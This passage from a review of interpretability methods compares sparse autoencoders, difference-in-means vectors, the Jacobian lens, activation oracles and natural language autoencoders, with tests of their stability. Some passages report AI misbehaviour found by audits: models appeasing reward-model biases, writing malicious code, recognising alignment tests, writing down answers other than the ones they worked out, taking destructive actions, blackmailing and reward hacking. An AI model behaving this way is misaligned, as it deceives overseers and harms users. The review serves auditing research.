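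Part of the success could also come from the embeddings rather than the SAE. Peng and colleagues report that selecting features directly from the embeddings gave worse hypotheses, but this is a weak baseline for the same reason that single coordinates of the residual stream are. NLParam is a better baseline because it learns its units from the labels, much as a probe does. It produced about half as many significant hypotheses as the SAE method.

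The SAE also added to what researchers already knew about the speeches. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counting these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, 33 of which were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases.

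### Comparing collections of text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value of each of 65,536 latents computed from the model's activations at layer 50. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from any model or person.

To compare two collections, the researchers calculate how often each latent is active in each collection and rank the latents by the difference. They write new descriptions for the top 200 and use a language model to summarise these as at most ten hypotheses. They compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4's answers tended to point out ambiguities in a question and invite the user to continue the conversation. Its answer to one riddle about eggs in a carton pointed out that the question was about a basket, which the riddle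 had not mentioned.

In the baseline, a language model compared answers to the same prompt and summarised or clustered the differences. On average, the baseline found smaller differences between the models than the SAE did, and it cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saved the most when comparing many models, because the latent values for each text can be reused. Both methods relied on one language model to write the hypotheses and another to check them.

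The SAE's advantage was clearer in a search for properties that occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted correlations among 990 ordinary ones. For example, the Croatian texts contained many emojis. They recovered the planted correlations by looking for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated descriptions. A language model given all 1,000 texts and asked for correlations found the planted ones in some runs but missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts. Counting how often two latents occur together doesn't depend on the order, so an SAE seems well suited to this task.

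A researcher could also compare two collections without an SAE. Each text is already labelled by the collection it belongs to, so they could compute the difference-in-means between Grok-4's answers and those of the other models. This would give one direction that combines every average difference, including style, length and subject matter. The researcher would still have to separate and identify those differences, which an SAE largely does for them.

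### Reading activations through the vocabulary

A researcher can also look for unnamed concepts in residual activations without training an SAE. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers introduce the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For a given layer, they calculate

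J = average of ∂x′/∂x

where x is the residual activation at one token of that layer and x′ is the activation at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in x affects x′, and the average covers many tokens in 1,000 prompts. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary as

scores = W · norm(J x)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Each row of WJ is therefore a concept direction for one vocabulary token. Averaging over many prompts leaves the effects that an activation tends to have in general, rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying a direction by W alone, as Gerlach did to find the words that latents promote, is an older method called the logit lens. It works well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones.

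For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's readings for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require an unspoken step like this one, the swap produced the expected answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

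The lens can also show a planned rhyme. After a first line ending in "night", it showed "fight" before the model had started the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed both the last word and the one before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light". This is very similar to the "rabbit" example that Peng and colleagues use to support SAEs, so discovering a planned rhyme doesn't necessarily require an SAE. However, the researchers already knew from the earlier study that models plan rhymes.

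Gurnee and colleagues also looked at a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, the same kind of objective as in the 2025 audit. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These results are promising for auditing, but the researchers knew what each model had learned, so the important words were easier to recognise than they would be in a blind audit.

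### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

In its basic form, the lens can only show single tokens. Another of Peng and colleagues' examples is a model adding 36 and 59, in which Lindsey and colleagues found latents for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. No single word names that concept, so the lens would probably miss it or show only related words.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how many characters a line contained. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens finds what the model can report or reason with flexibly, and that much routine processing happens elsewhere.

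Their comparison with SAE latents fits this explanation. Only a small fraction of latents had decoder directions aligned with the lens's directions, and the others were mostly about syntax and other low-level details. The lens leaves these out, which helps someone who wants to know what a model is reasoning about, but the SAE gives a fuller inventory of what the model represents.

The researchers also computed an ordinary direction for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 lens directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of such a direction's squared length. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers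 in 59 percent of trials when they used only the small part captured by the lens directions, and in 5 percent when they used the much larger remainder. Most of a direction computed from averages may therefore have little to do with the model's ability to name the concept.

The remainder can still be useful. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions throughout the middle layers, except those for words the model was about to output. This reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. In the much smaller Pythia model, removing one sentiment direction had greatly reduced accuracy on film reviews. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a researcher studying how a model classifies sentiment would probably learn more from labelled activations than from the lens.

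### Models that describe activations

Language models can also learn to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. They trained the oracles on about a million examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three kinds of training example: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the activations.

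Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 10 GPU hours. Researchers train it on the original model's activations and can then use it on fine-tuned versions without retraining it. An auditor can ask it an open question, such as what the model is trying to achieve, without naming the goal. The training uses many labelled examples, but they needn't include the concept the auditor finds.

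It is hard to tell whether an oracle's correct answer comes from the model's own computations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. It might then correctly describe a user as frightened because the words suggest fear, even if the model had not inferred this. An oracle can also fail to report what an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

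A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a residual activation in words without needing a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two language models to do this. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both models together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

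This works like an SAE, but with text in place of the latent values. The text needs no separate labelling step, whereas the output of SAEs and similar tools still has to be interpreted, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still contain a false detail about what the activation represents.

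The auditing results therefore matter more than how convincing the descriptions sound. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model in an automated benchmark. Agents that could use an NLA did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. All the successful teams in the 2025 audit had the training data, so this result is a useful step towards audits by people outside the company that trained a model.

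Anthropic is still researching SAEs as well as these methods. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool and includes preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic's have included results from both SAE latents and emotion vectors. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card (2025), researchers ranked latents by how much more active they had become on alignment tests over the course of training. Several of the latents they found related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. Suppressing such latents made the model misbehave more often in some of the tests. The researchers could use the ranking to decide which concepts to examine, which is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind.

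The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out one answer to a problem but repeatedly wrote down another. SAE latents for panic and anxiety were active in some of these cases. To test for panic with an emotion vector, a researcher would first have had to suspect that it was present.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports results from emotion vectors as well as SAE latents. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. In earlier experiments on Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and reward hacking. A vector that makes one model safer in one situation may therefore not help with another model or another kind of misbehaviour.

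## Whether the extracted concepts are stable and used by the model

The panic latents in Claude Opus 4.6 help explain its wrong answers only if they correspond to something the model uses. If they do, a second SAE trained on the same model should also contain them, and the model should respond more strongly to their directions than to arbitrary ones. Concept directions from labelled activations should pass the same kind of test.

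### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's initial weights are set by a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

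By this measure, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of each one's latents appeared in none of the others. Wider SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs.

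Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore doesn't capture all of the model's concepts, though it can still describe the activations usefully.

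In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on residual activations from GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, to see which latents recur. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. This is higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but here only the decoder directions had to match, and the two studies used different models and widths.

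Most latents were either stable, recurring in nearly every SAE, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. A latent for a broad meaning such as sadness is therefore probably more likely to recur than one for a word fragment.

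The unstable latents also had something in common across seeds, because together they spanned similar subspaces. Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional subspace with latents along its four axes, and another uses the directions

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent counts as recurring, even though both sets span the same subspace. Low overlap between seeds therefore doesn't mean the SAEs found unrelated parts of the model.

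Difference-in-means has no random seed, so the same examples always give the same vector. The vector does depend on which examples are used. The arousal axis, for instance, changed when researchers used different stories.

### Splitting and absorption

The dictionary width also affects which latents an SAE finds, as the splitting of the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet showed. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting with a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), a k-sparse probe selects the best latents for a letter, and the concept counts as split if adding another latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting makes a concept harder to find, but a researcher can still recover it by combining the latents.

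Feature absorption is harder to notice. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent can then stay inactive on "lion" because the "lion" latent has absorbed the information that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to leave a general latent inactive when a more specific latent can represent the same information. Suppose the activation for "lion" contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with L and one for the rest of what the model represents about lions. Using a separate latent for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "lion" latent that points along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same activation perfectly with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the SAE gets a lower penalty by leaving the "starts with L" latent inactive.

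*A is for Absorption* found that when the latent labeled for a first letter was inactive, the absorbing latent could carry the first-letter information that affected the model's output. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as a logistic probe on the raw activations. Tuning the SAE reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

A latent can therefore track a concept correctly in most texts but fail to activate in some of the most obvious cases. A general latent for sadness might be inactive on the word "grief" if "grief" has its own latent, although these studies did not test that example. For an auditor, an inactive latent is weaker evidence that a concept is absent than an active latent is that it is present.

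Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases when fewer latents are active, but overlap between seeds decreased when more latents were active.

### Interference between latents

Latents that represent different concepts can also overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle between two decoder directions doesn't show how much they interfere, because the latents might never be active together. They define the effective interference between latents 1 and 2 as

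I = (d₁·d₂) × (average of f₁f₂)

where both directions have length 1 and the average covers all inputs.

In the two-dimensional example, the directions for joy and exclamation have a dot product of −0.5. When joy is 2 and exclamation is 1, their interaction is −0.5 × 2 × 1 = −1. The two parts have squared lengths of 4 and 1, and their sum has a squared length of 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, because the interaction is counted twice, once for each order of the pair. If joy and exclamation never occurred together, their effective interference would be zero, even though the angle between them would be the same.

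Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on residual activations from Pythia-160M. During training, the overlap between directions across the whole dictionary increased, but effective interference fell from its peak. This is consistent with their theory that training mainly separates latents that are active together.

Most SAEs let the encoder and decoder use different directions. In these SAEs, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the squared length of the reconstruction. Although the decoder directions of active latents overlapped, the encoder largely kept the overlap from affecting the latents' readings, much as the corrected encoder weights did in the two-dimensional example.

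This makes it hard to say how much of an activation belongs to one latent. But the study measured interactions between an SAE's latents, which may not be the model's own concepts. A large interaction also doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction worse or change the model's behaviour.

### SAEs on random models

Researchers often treat easily described latents as a sign that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

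For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights were similar. In smaller models, scores were higher with trained weights. The researchers also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token appeared, and the scores were close to chance.

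A transformer with random weights still starts with a consistent vector for each token, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word, and a description of that word will predict the latent's activity well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

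A good description score therefore doesn't by itself show that a latent reflects learned computation. Heap and colleagues' measure of token variety suggests that SAEs do find more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones, and they don't claim otherwise. Directions from labelled examples can also depend on vocabulary, as the control with Gemma's input embeddings showed for emotion vectors.

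### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but prevented part of the SAE from learning. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder's directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

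The table gives results for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other measures are for BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. Guessing would score 0.5 on both description accuracy and probing accuracy. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about the subject stay the same. The editing scores cover several levels of sparsity.

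| SAE | Explained variance | Description accuracy | Probe on one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | – | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | – | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | – | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging for SAEs. An SAE with more than 70,000 latents will often have one that fits a labelled concept, even when that latent's encoder direction is random. So a latent that separates happy texts from sad ones is weak evidence that the SAE has learned a concept of happiness.

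The other results are less damaging than they look. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with one originally at right angles to it. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so training can still change the directions substantially within that limit. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can also still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the description test measures. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents had a description accuracy above 0.7.

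Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. So reconstruction can be fairly good even when most of the dictionary is wrong. The researchers say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method.

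### Nudging activations in an early layer

Most tests so far concern SAEs. In a preliminary experiment from 2026, researchers compared SAE latents and difference-in-means directions by measuring how much changes along each affect a model's later layers. They reasoned that a model storing many concepts in superposition must be robust to small amounts of interference. A small change in a random direction should therefore have little effect on later layers, while a change along a direction the model uses should have a larger effect.

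The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They took the residual activation at the last token of a prompt, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. They rotated it towards a chosen direction in small steps, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

They tried three kinds of direction:

- Difference-in-means for English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, or male and female, from 30 matched prompts per class. They tested these on ten other prompts.
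- The decoder directions of ten SAE latents that were strongly active on the prompt.
- Differences between the activations of random web texts. These are a stricter baseline than purely random vectors because they tend to follow directions in which activations vary a lot.

Turning the activation along a difference-in-means direction affected the late layer at much smaller angles than turning it along a random direction. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. The results were similar when the researchers added a vector without fixing the activation's length, started at layer 8 of Gemma, or measured the change in the model's predictions instead.

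The researchers take this as evidence that SAE latents are not the features the model computes with. One objection is that a latent already active on an English prompt represents something the prompt contains, so increasing it might not change much. They partly answered this by also testing latents active on Mandarin text, and got similar results. But a single latent may cover only a small part of what distinguishes Mandarin from English, while difference-in-means combines all of it. A direction built from several Mandarin latents would be a fairer comparison.

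Using an early layer may also have hurt the SAEs, since the latents that Arad and colleagues found best for steering were mostly in late layers. The experiment shows that difference-in-means directions for these concepts are unusual directions for the model, but not that each represents only one concept. The concepts tested were also much broader than most emotions.

Ablation experiments suggest that models do use some latents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for latents whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". About a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria. They removed such latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with another latent that was equally active at the same token. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the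 coherent latent had the larger effect on the token it promotes most.

This shows that some latents change the model's output in a predictable way. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the researchers selected latents that point towards particular output tokens and then measured those tokens on the prompts that activated the latents most. Other latents may affect the model usefully in ways this test misses, such as by changing which tokens later layers attend to.

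### Looking for 950 concepts in steering vectors

If steering vectors and SAE latents both represent the model's concepts, a vector for a concept should contain the matching latent. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and from CryptoBench, a set of security concepts. It used four steering methods at five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the matching latent was among the top 20 in each vector's SAE decomposition.

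The matching latent was among the 20 selected at most 0.4 percent of the time, or for about four concepts in 950. Choosing 20 latents at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would find it for about one concept. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors computed without training aligned with some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were almost at right angles to the matching latents.

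One explanation is that steering vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after. A vector could make the model write about a concept by changing style, format or several related concepts at once. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) likewise describes differences between activations as mixtures of overlapping concepts.

But difference-in-means vectors do contain information about the intended concept. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates texts from a vector and has a language model pick the vector's concept from ten similar candidates. When the researchers substituted texts generated from a different AxBench vector, the model picked that other vector's concept 97 percent of the time. A vector can pass this test if it also contains other information, but not if it contains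 only formatting information. The method identified concepts about as well as a natural language autoencoder and better than the Jacobian lens.

The latents might instead have the wrong labels, which was a problem in AxBench. Gerlach's steering vectors, for example, rarely included the described latent. Feature splitting would also spread a concept over several latents, while Shukla's test checks for a particular one. Part of the concept may also lie in the reconstruction error, which the latents don't capture.

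An informal experiment, *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering*, suggests that the match can be better when researchers look for a group of latents. It ranked latents by how closely they aligned with a steering direction for neuroticism. The latents related to neuroticism had a median rank of 70, and 11 of them were in the top 32. A direction rebuilt from 32 latents still steered the model. The experiment covered only one trait, so it doesn't show how often such a match occurs.

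The SAE encoder could also give the wrong decomposition, since its bias can outweigh a short steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* explains why making the vector longer doesn't fix this. Ordinary activations contain some components whatever the text, and the encoder's bias cancels them. Subtracting one average activation from another to get a steering vector removes these components, but the encoder still applies its bias.

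Another problem is that the encoder cannot give latents negative values. Of the latents active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51 percent were more active on the negative prompts, so their values should have been negative. The encoder sets these values to zero, and it can also give positive values to unrelated latents that point in nearly the opposite direction.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trained an SAE on steering vectors instead of activations. After filtering, 36 of the SAE's latents remained, compared with 13 randomly chosen steering vectors. The latents usually scored better at extracting concepts, but the random vectors that passed the filter often beat difference-in-means, so part of the improvement came from the filter.

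The encoder can't explain all of Shukla's results. It doesn't affect the angle between a gradient-trained vector and a latent's decoder direction, so the right angles found for these vectors reflect a real mismatch. Either the vector or the latent may fail to represent the concept, and the data don't show which.

A further test could choose latents using labelled examples instead of descriptions. It could also encode the activations before subtracting them, to avoid the encoder's problems with difference vectors. If the right latents then appeared in the difference-in-means vectors, wrong labels or the encoder would explain much of the original failure. Including some vectors made from known latents would also help check that the test can find a match when there is one.
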